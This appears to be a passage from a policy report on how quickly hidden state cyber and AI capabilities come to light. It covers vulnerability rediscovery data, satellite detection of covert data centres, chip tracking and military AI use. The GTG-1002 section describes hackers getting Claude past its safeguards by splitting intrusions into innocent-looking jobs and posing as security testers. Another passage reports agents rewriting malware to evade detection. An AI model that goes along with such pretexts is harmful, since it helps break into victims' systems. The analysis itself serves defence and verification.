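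*Taking Stock*, a Harvard study (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), examined 2,679 flaws reported to software makers. Overall, 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures correct the first version of the study, which had counted some automatic duplicates from Google's testing software and repeat reports from the same person. The OpenSSL figure is probably still too low. OpenSSL's records credit only one team with finding Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had gone unnoticed for years, but two teams found it within days of each other.

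More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But Herr and colleagues could observe a flaw only until the manufacturer fixed it, so their data could not include rediscoveries that would have taken years. A flaw that nobody rediscovers in the first month may still be rediscovered later.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) measured how long attackers had used flaws before they became public. They identified malicious files that exploited published flaws, then searched download records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for each file's first appearance. A file that appeared before its flaw became public had been part of a zero-day attack.

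"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that were exploited before they were publicly disclosed, 11 of which had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. They may have lasted longer, because the download records began only in February 2008. In the 30-month case, Stuxnet and a different program that made the earlier attacks both exploited the flaw before the public knew about it.

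The most recent figures on intruders come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and nearly 400 for the BRICKSTORM campaign. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack monitoring software. The overall median is low partly because it includes criminals who reveal themselves by locking their victims' files and demanding payment.

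### Why the answers run from days to years

These studies do not contradict one another, because each starts and stops the clock at different events.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant, all intrusions | Intruder gets in | Somebody notices | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | Intruder gets in | Somebody notices | Median 122 days |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | First report of a flaw | Second report | Average just under 1.5 months |
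| Bilge and Dumitras | First known attack | Flaw becomes public | Average 312 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery of a flaw | Flaw becomes public | Average 6.9 years |

One state operation could produce several of these figures. Suppose a service finds a flaw in 2010, first uses it in 2015 and breaks into a particular ministry in March 2016. The ministry notices in July, and the flaw becomes public in December. The intruder went unnoticed for four months, attackers used the flaw for almost two years, and the flaw stayed secret for more than six years.

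*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) gives a much shorter figure for zero-days, a median of nine days and an average of 34, based on 937 flaws. In one of its databases, 71.3% of the flaws were patched the same day the count began. That count must start around the time defenders learn of a flaw, because attackers would seldom begin using one on the day it is patched. The short figure measures how fast manufacturers respond and is almost no guide to how long states can keep a flaw secret.

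### From 5.7% a year to a half-life

RAND's other well-known result is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days each year. If the rate were constant, 94.3% of the flaws would remain secret after one year and 94.3% of those after the next. The time until half are known is the value of t for which

0.943^t = 0.5

so t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.943 = 11.8 years. The average life at that rate would be even longer, about 17 years, because a few flaws last for decades.

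That is far from the 6.9-year average in the same study. An average of 6.9 years at constant risk implies that about 13.5% of flaws become public each year and that half are known after 6.9 × ln 2 = 4.8 years. The measured survival curve is close to this but well above the 5.7% rate:

| Years since discovery | Public at 5.7% a year | Public on RAND's survival curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 8% | 25% |
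| 5.1 | 26% | 50% |
| 9.5 | 43% | 75% |

Part of the gap arises because 5.7% is the median of the yearly rates, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. A stockpile that lost 2% in one year, 5.7% in the next and 25% in the third would have a median yearly loss of 5.7%. Losing 5.7% every year would add up to a 16% loss over three years, but this stockpile would have lost 31%. RAND's yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The yearly calculation also seems to have included flaws of uncertain status in the stockpile, while the survival analysis left them out.

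The survival curve is better for estimating how long a particular flaw will stay secret because it follows each flaw from its own date of discovery. Half of such a stockpile would be public after about five years, not twelve.

Neither figure covers flaws that a rival also finds and keeps secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this is what critics of government secrecy mostly worry about. Ablon and Bogart say the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be larger than their figure, because the services may use similar methods, or smaller, because a service that already has a few ways into a product has little reason to look for more. Herr and colleagues offer a little evidence on this overlap. Of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools, one had already appeared in someone else's attacks. They warn against treating this as a 20% rate, since nobody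 outside the agency knows how much of its stockpile leaked.

### What the record leaves out

The case table contains only capabilities that eventually became known. A cipher that an agency broke in 1985 and still reads today would belong in the table with a lag of more than 40 years, but nobody outside the agency could add it. RAND avoided most of this problem because the stockpile's owner gave it access to flaws that were still secret. Historians of state capabilities rarely get such access, so the missing cases probably make the table's medians too short.

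Known lags for recent tools are also short because any tools with longer lags are still hidden. Suppose states build the same number of tools every year, and each stays hidden for between one and 20 years, with all lags equally likely. By the end of 2026, all the tools from 2006 would be public, with a median lag of 10.5 years. Of the tools from 2020, only those with lags of six years or less would be public, and their median lag would be 3.5 years. Detection would seem to have become three times faster even though the true lags had not changed. In the case table, none of the four capabilities first used in 2019 or later took much more than four years to become public, but a tool first used in 2019 could not yet have a lag above seven years. Better defences probably explain some of the improvement, but we cannot tell how much from these cases.

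Even counts of zero-days exploited in a recent year are provisional. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Google tracked 90 for 2025, but Google Threat Intelligence Group says its numbers may change as people discover past incidents.

Famous cases are over-represented too. Journalists and historians write about operations that were large, successful or embarrassing, while spying tools that a ministry's technicians removed within a week are left out, so the recorded lags are too long. Many of the cases are also not independent. Six of the 25 rows rely on the Shadow Brokers' leak for an important date, and if the files were stolen in a year other than 2013, several detection lags would change together.

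Public dates also overstate how long rivals remained ignorant, as the gap between four and ten years in the seven quiet cases suggests. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can calculate their net effect without knowing what remains hidden. As a rough guide, the medians suggest that a rival takes a few years to notice a capability and that the public often takes a decade.

### What AI bug hunting has changed

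The RAND, Harvard and Symantec figures cover a period when people found flaws by hand or with simple automated tests. AI systems now search code on a much larger scale. The main public catalogue of software flaws gained 39,638 entries from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Monthly additions rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

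Old flaws matter most for a stockpile, because a state may have held them for years. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. This count covers only flaws that researchers can date, which include most entries for the Linux kernel but only 2–3% of the others. AI's share of the increase is uncertain, because only 2.4–2.8% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but most entries list no tool.

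If the flaws a state holds were as easy to find as other old, severe flaws, their yearly risk of exposure would also rise 6 to 11 times. RAND's average implies that half a stockpile becomes public in 4.8 years. At the higher risk, that would take roughly five to ten months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the state. RAND's data end a decade before the surge, and a service can choose to keep the flaws that AI systems have trouble finding.

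An experiment on the core of Windows gives more direct evidence that such flaws now expire quickly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) used AI models to find flaws in one version of Windows, then tested the findings on a version nine months newer. Microsoft's updates had blocked 138 of the 248 findings, so a state that had found the same flaws at the start would have lost more than half of them in nine months. At the rate implied by RAND's average, it would have lost about 10%. The comparison is rough, because the test required only that a flaw crash the computer, and many such flaws would be useless to a spy.

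The same study suggests that states using similar AI models may find many of the same flaws. In a second experiment, repeated runs produced 324 zero-day findings but only 125 distinct flaws, so each flaw was found 2.6 times on average. But in the main experiment, the models found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in the meantime, so a well-chosen flaw could still stay secret for years.

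A state may be able to keep exploiting a software flaw for months after others find it, because many flaws are not fixed quickly. Companies that scan their own code have shipped many more fixes than before, but outside maintainers have fixed only 5–26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, according to Lbath and colleagues. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws by November 2026. In a sample of advisories from one large disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

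So far, there is little sign that AI bug hunting has taken away flaws that attackers were already using. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied companies in Project Glasswing, which gives selected firms access to an advanced Anthropic model. Attackers were not using the extra flaws these companies found, and the number of zero-days exploited in the companies' products did not change. However, these companies had only about four exploited zero-days a month, and attackers had developed most of them before the project began, so an effect could take longer than six months to appear.

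Attackers use AI as well. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Google also found that the number of exploitations had almost doubled, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). But research described in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws discovered by AI.

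A state that loses one flaw may also be able to replace it. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and AI can speed up the search for the next flaw. Lbath and colleagues see no sign yet that old software is running out of flaws. Individual exploits may therefore expire much sooner than in RAND's data, while the state's ability to break in lasts as long as before. Bug hunting also does little to expose an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, as Volt Typhoon did, or a codebreaker who works on recorded messages at home.

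## Finding a hidden AI training project

A handful of people can write a spying tool on ordinary computers, but training a leading AI model takes an industrial-scale computing facility. Training means running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting its internal numbers step by step. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

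Researchers usually measure the size of an AI data centre in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand of them draw about 10 megawatts (MW). *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, ran on 237 MW and had cost $9 billion.

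The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also reports that a data centre takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build. A rival that watches the construction can therefore learn of a training site before anyone trains a model there. In the terms used for software, detection (t2) can come before the capability exists (t0), which is not known to have happened with any of the 25 capabilities in the earlier table.

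### What satellite images show

A large data centre is fairly easy to recognise from above. Analysts look for a big hall with a flat, pale roof next to an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity the building uses becomes heat. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

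Images can expose false claims about construction. On 21 April 2025, the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Estimates of capacity from images are less precise. Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by the AI company xAI, has a published capacity of 300 MW, and Epoch AI's method of estimating power from cooling equipment gives a range of 200–500 MW.

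In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images show little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that nobody can see the chips but adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

These methods work best on sites that analysts already know about. The federation's study covers only sites of at least 50–100 MW and describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. When Epoch AI can't find a site in published images, it uses AI tools to search for documents, such as building permits, that give the address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch combined images of turbines and batteries at xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, with Elon Musk's tweets to conclude that 110,000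 chips were running there. A secret military project would not publish its permits, and its director would not discuss it publicly.

### How detection changes with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre weaken as it gets smaller. It concludes that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has deliberately hidden them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

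| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres worldwide above this power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling equipment of a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious in a way that a single chiller on a medium-sized building is not.

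The 10 MW figure comes from a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Even a perfect score on sites above 10 MW would be weak evidence if the sample was small. If a program recognises 20 sites out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Such a test also can't include data centres whose locations are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

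If a classifier searches satellite images of a million buildings for one secret site and wrongly flags one building in a thousand, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Analysts will then need another method to find the site among the flagged buildings. Satellite images are therefore most useful as a first filter.

Power records can help narrow the list because a data centre uses roughly the same amount of electricity day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern, and the United States alone has 137 known ones, some as large as 500 MW. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. A rival state can also order its electricity companies not to share their records. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but their pictures also show only the outside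 of a building, and a state can close its airspace.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Little research exists on this question, so the estimate is uncertain.

### Counting the chips

Governments could try to account for the chips instead of looking for buildings. This is fairly practical for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced chips, three companies supply the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would still have to find the chips that companies had already sold.

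Public records don't show who owns many of the world's leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million of these chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China and 3.36 million elsewhere, some of them held by smaller known companies. Most of these 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce that number to about a million, which would set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be well below that limit and still be large, since Colossus had 200,000 chips when it was one of the world's largest training sites.

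An investigator may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large, visible facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems, an estimated 10–20% of those that exist. A government that can demand customer records from manufacturers should find considerably more.

Sales records can miss chips that a company assembles later from parts. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, reports that the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components before American export controls took effect. The records also don't show what buyers do with their chips. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for running finished models, but the Chinese company Tencent installed some in a facility used to train a large model, very likely in breach of American rules.

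### Informants and intercepts

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the ones a state has declared. They suggest four main ways of doing it:

- Inspectors could check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.
- Whistleblowers could report a secret project.
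- Interviewers could look for inconsistencies in what AI staff tell them.
- National intelligence services could use informants, intercepts and hacking.

Another option is to build chips or servers that block prohibited work, which would make a hidden cluster useless, but nobody has yet made the hardware secure enough. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and suppliers' records as supplementary because a determined state could evade them. But evading them would involve more contractors and employees, any of whom might talk.

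AI projects currently need many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others, such as the workers who built and maintained the data centres. For a team the size of Gemini's, the leak formula discussed earlier gives a chance of a leak over three years of about 1.5% if each person's yearly risk of leaking is four in a million, and 61% if it is 250 in a million. Neither figure accounts for a rival actively recruiting spies.

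AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Companies are already automating much of their engineers' work, although a secret project would still need leaders and people to maintain its equipment. A smaller project would have fewer potential informants, but a single informant may be enough to reveal it to a rival, as Ivy Bells showed.

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to leading AI research, few enough that intelligence services could watch for unusual hiring. Financial records might also reveal a project that rents chips. To encourage informants, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and paying rewards like those of the American securities regulator. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

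International inspectors would probably rely on national intelligence services for many leads. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

### How much computing power China could divert

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a country could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Its supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that if China began a year before the agreement, it could secretly set aside 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

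The estimate assumes that the United States is competent at tracking chips and China at diverting them. A less competent American effort could miss much more. But "unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, and the United States might have strong suspicions long before meeting it. The estimate also covers only what China could have at the start of the agreement and leaves out the chance that somebody finds the project later.

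Even a small share would be a lot of computing power. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the secret project has about 500,000, two and a half times as many as Google has in Omaha. Koopmanschap and Barten consider concealment difficult even at a much smaller size, so later detection seems likely if the chips are in one place.

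Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) why the AI Futures Project considers this risk tolerable. Governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that China would have no reason to try.

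One reader replied that China might gain from the agreement simply because it slowed America down, and could also run a secret project. This is a good objection, because whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the consequences of being caught as well as the chance of winning.

Other critics focus on algorithms, the methods used to train and run models. Plan A makes research public, so a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries. The AI Futures Project answers that countries should make progress mainly by adding computing power, which a secret project cannot copy from a published paper. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040*, as the scenario is also known, argues that limits on giant clusters may still not be enough if researchers can keep communicating.

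The range is best understood as an informed judgement about a hypothetical agreement. It depends on governments having much better information than the public. Even after further public research, about a million chips might remain untraced, which is about 5% of the total and more than three times the top of the range.

### Which features shorten the lag

A large training site should be quicker to discover than secret software because it takes a year or more to build, its most important parts come from a few companies, and it usually needs hundreds of skilled people. It is also easier to attribute, because a data centre stands on some state's territory and other states can at least ask that state to explain it. By contrast, Western agencies formally attributed the Snake spying tool only nine years after its exposure.

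But a rival could know about a site for years without knowing what its models can do. The same chips can train a chatbot or a system for planning air strikes, and a satellite image would look the same in either case. As with codebreaking, the work also takes place entirely at home, so it leaves no sample of the software on a rival's computers.

Even a company that operates openly can surprise people. Only close followers of AI had heard of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek before it released its R1 model in January 2025. The release led outsiders to rethink the state of the AI race, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

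### How the visible part shrinks

Research on better algorithms can take far less computing power than training. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett on the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about three and a half days to perform that many operations. No known method can reliably find every cluster that small.

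The other half needed more. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group could therefore discover promising methods almost invisibly but would have to use more chips to find out which ones worked at scale.

Whether a training site is large enough to see depends on how strict an agreement is. Four draft agreements listed by Koopmanschap and Barten would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Again assuming that chips run at 40% of their top speed, clusters of different sizes would reach those limits in roughly these times:

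| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

A violator would need a very large site or several years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the project. A cluster too small to recognise from space could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. The draft with the lower limit also calls for monitoring any cluster with more than 16 H100s, which would be possible only by tracking the chips themselves.

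Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. If that number fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

Chips are also becoming more efficient. Google's Omaha site uses about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects this to fall to about 0.44 kilowatts by the third quarter of 2028, when the site would run 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW. If algorithms also improved at the assumed rate, a project that needs all of Omaha's 237 MW today would need only about 10 MW two years later.

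An agreement could slow both trends by restricting research and chip production. Scher informally estimates that making leading AI research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though that depends on how well governments enforce the ban. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade equipment is enough to train a dangerous model, agreements between states that don't trust each other will become impossible. Baker and colleagues likewise doubt that any agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use the delay to understand the newest models and build defences before others can copy them.

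## Finding military uses of AI

A state can build a secret military AI system by adapting an existing model, including one that anybody may download, instead of training a leading model in secret. It can adapt the model to choose targets, analyse intelligence or break into computers. This takes so little hardware that the methods for finding large data centres are almost no help in detecting this work.

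### Adapting an existing model

A Chinese patent shows how engineers might adapt a general AI model for military intelligence. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025) reports that a research institute belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied for the patent in October 2024. The institute would start with ChatGLM, a freely available Chinese model. Its engineers would sort spies' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and other intelligence into nine datasets, then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on these specialised examples.

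Fine-tuning can leave most of a model unchanged. Models store what they have learned in large grids of numbers. In one common method, engineers keep a grid fixed and train two narrow strips of numbers beside it. If the grid is 8,192 by 8,192 and each strip is 8,192 by 16, the grid holds about 67 million numbers and the strips together hold 262,144, about 0.4% as many.

In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory asked for just sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with the help of Chinese language models, the largest of which has about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so fine-tuning the largest model on a billion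 tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish in about 18 hours.

The lowest training limit in the draft agreements described earlier, 10²⁴ operations, is more than 2,000 times higher. The draft that sets this limit also calls for monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s, so this laboratory's order would have been just small enough to avoid monitoring.

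Inspectors who found the chips would still have to work out what they were used for. In August 2025 a Chinese military unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to analyse flight paths and compare images. The system was also meant to translate, extract key information, answer questions and write documents, which would be useful in any large office.

### How earlier uses came to light

In 2019 American intelligence agencies investigated Chinese fentanyl trafficking in an operation called Sable Spear. Their contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to find twice as many companies in suspicious trade as human analysts working alone, and 400% more people. Officials publicised the results and gave them to Beijing. But Bajak (2024) reported only in May 2024, in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, that the firm had used generative AI, the kind that can write text,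 to summarise evidence.

The operation went undisclosed for about five years, even though it used unclassified data and officials were proud of it. Part of the delay may reflect a lack of interest, since few people had heard of generative AI before ChatGPT. The case also shows that a rival can hold the results of an AI system without learning about the system, since a list of suspect companies does not reveal what software helped to compile it.

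Insiders and journalists exposed Israel's targeting systems much sooner. In November 2023, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel was using AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza, citing sources in military intelligence and the air force. By December the military was openly describing one such system, the Gospel, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). On 3 April 2024, *+972* and its sister publication *Local Call* revealed another, Lavender, which the army had used to identify people to kill (*Fortune*, 2024). Lavender ranked Gaza's entire population by how likely each person was to be a militant, according to *+972 Magazine*'s *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*.

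Lavender became public about six months after the war began, but the system may be older. The Conversation points to earlier hints, including Israel's claim to have fought an "AI war" in 2021. The Israeli military denies that Lavender is an AI system. Bomb damage cannot settle that dispute, because it looks the same whether software or an analyst picked the target.

Outsiders learned of the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek mainly from the military's procurement documents. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first of these documents to name the company appeared in February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references, some of them to the same documents. On 23 June, Reuters (2025) reported that an American official had said DeepSeek was aiding China's military. The public therefore knew of the military's use within about four months of the first known request.

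Contractors' claims added some detail. The Chinese company TRS said it had begun building on a DeepSeek model in April 2024. In its annual report a year later, it listed two military universities and "multiple defense departments" among the customers for its intelligence software. TRS has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and tenders show only what a unit wanted to buy. Haver found three likely attempts to buy generative AI for intelligence work and 15 possible ones where the documents were too vague to tell. In an investigation published in The Jerusalem Post, Reuters found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek but could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. How far China has deployed such systems is a state secret.

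Finding the documents is also difficult. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of relevant documents in six months of notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. If "dozens" means about 50, roughly one notice in 90,000 was relevant. Searching for the name DeepSeek makes the task manageable, but it would miss a notice from a unit that asked only for "data services", and the army could stop publishing its tenders.

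The United States has been fairly open about Maven, a Palantir software system that uses AI to help the military select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

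Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. By late November, nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven's existence and general capabilities were public, but even Anthropic still could not publicly account for a particular use of its model.

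### GTG-1002

Anthropic knew far more when hackers used Claude through its own service. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it named GTG-1002 using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

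The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Once a person had named a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for flaws and wrote an exploit. In one example this took one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude then collected passwords and tried them on other machines. In another example it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, and a person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

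Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. The requests reached several operations per second, too fast for people to have kept up, which confirmed that Claude was working largely on its own. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and authorities. It published its account in November, so the public learned of the operation about two months after Anthropic did. Anthropic has not published the date the attack began, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it took to detect.

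The evidence for how the group used AI is strong, because Anthropic could see the requests. The attribution to China is harder for outsiders to check, because the report includes no technical traces they could compare with other operations.

The victims could see much less. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available scanners, password crackers and similar tools, so technicians examining an attacked computer would have found the same tools that human hackers use. Each victim could also see only its own part of the campaign.

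### When a state runs its own model

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. A state can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it on its own servers without any company watching. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) concludes that most AI-enabled attacks will be much less visible than GTG-1002. Attackers can also spread their work across several services to help avoid detection. The hackers behind a compromise of Mexican government and water systems, which researchers discovered in February 2026, used both OpenAI's models and Claude.

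An AI developer may see a military project only if the project uses its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences who built software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The user went through 12 versions and changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software was also connected to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic saw the project because the user wrote the code with Claude, and would have missed it if the user had relied on the internal model alone.

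The same report shows how quickly a developer can act when it has access. A group of Russian freelancers began using Claude to build an armed drone swarm in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August, at most three and a half months later. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. But a ban does not undo earlier work. A weapons group in Yemen, for example, had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

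Egan and Nie argue that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used novel AI or ordinary methods. They compare this with the 2016 crash of Australia's online census. Officials suspected a foreign state and took months to establish that an amateur attack had exploited a badly built system.

Their claim is convincing if "systematic" is read strictly, because victims can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, a Russian program that requested commands from a language model while running on the victim's machine. The team could identify the AI because the program itself contacted it. In GTG-1002, Claude directed ordinary tools from outside the victims' networks, which left much less evidence of AI for the victims to find.

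AI can also make the intruder's software harder to recognise. Russian hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report had agents check whether security products detected their tools, then rewrite the tools until they passed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect such changes to shorten the useful life of any list of known malicious files. They propose five measures, which differ in how well they would work against a state running its own model:

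| Proposal | How it works | Against a state's own model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifiers | AI agents dealing with power, water and similar systems carry verifiable credentials | Attackers would avoid them, but defenders could treat unmarked agents as suspicious |
| Decoy systems | Fake targets attract attacking agents and record what they do | Useful with any model, if the agent takes the bait |
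| AI sorting of alerts | Software picks out the serious warnings from a flood of minor ones | Helps to find the attack, but not necessarily the AI behind it |
| Common alert format | AI companies report misuse quickly and in the same form | No help |
| Information exchange | AI and cloud companies combine their fragments of an operation | Little help unless the state rents computers or uses commercial models too |

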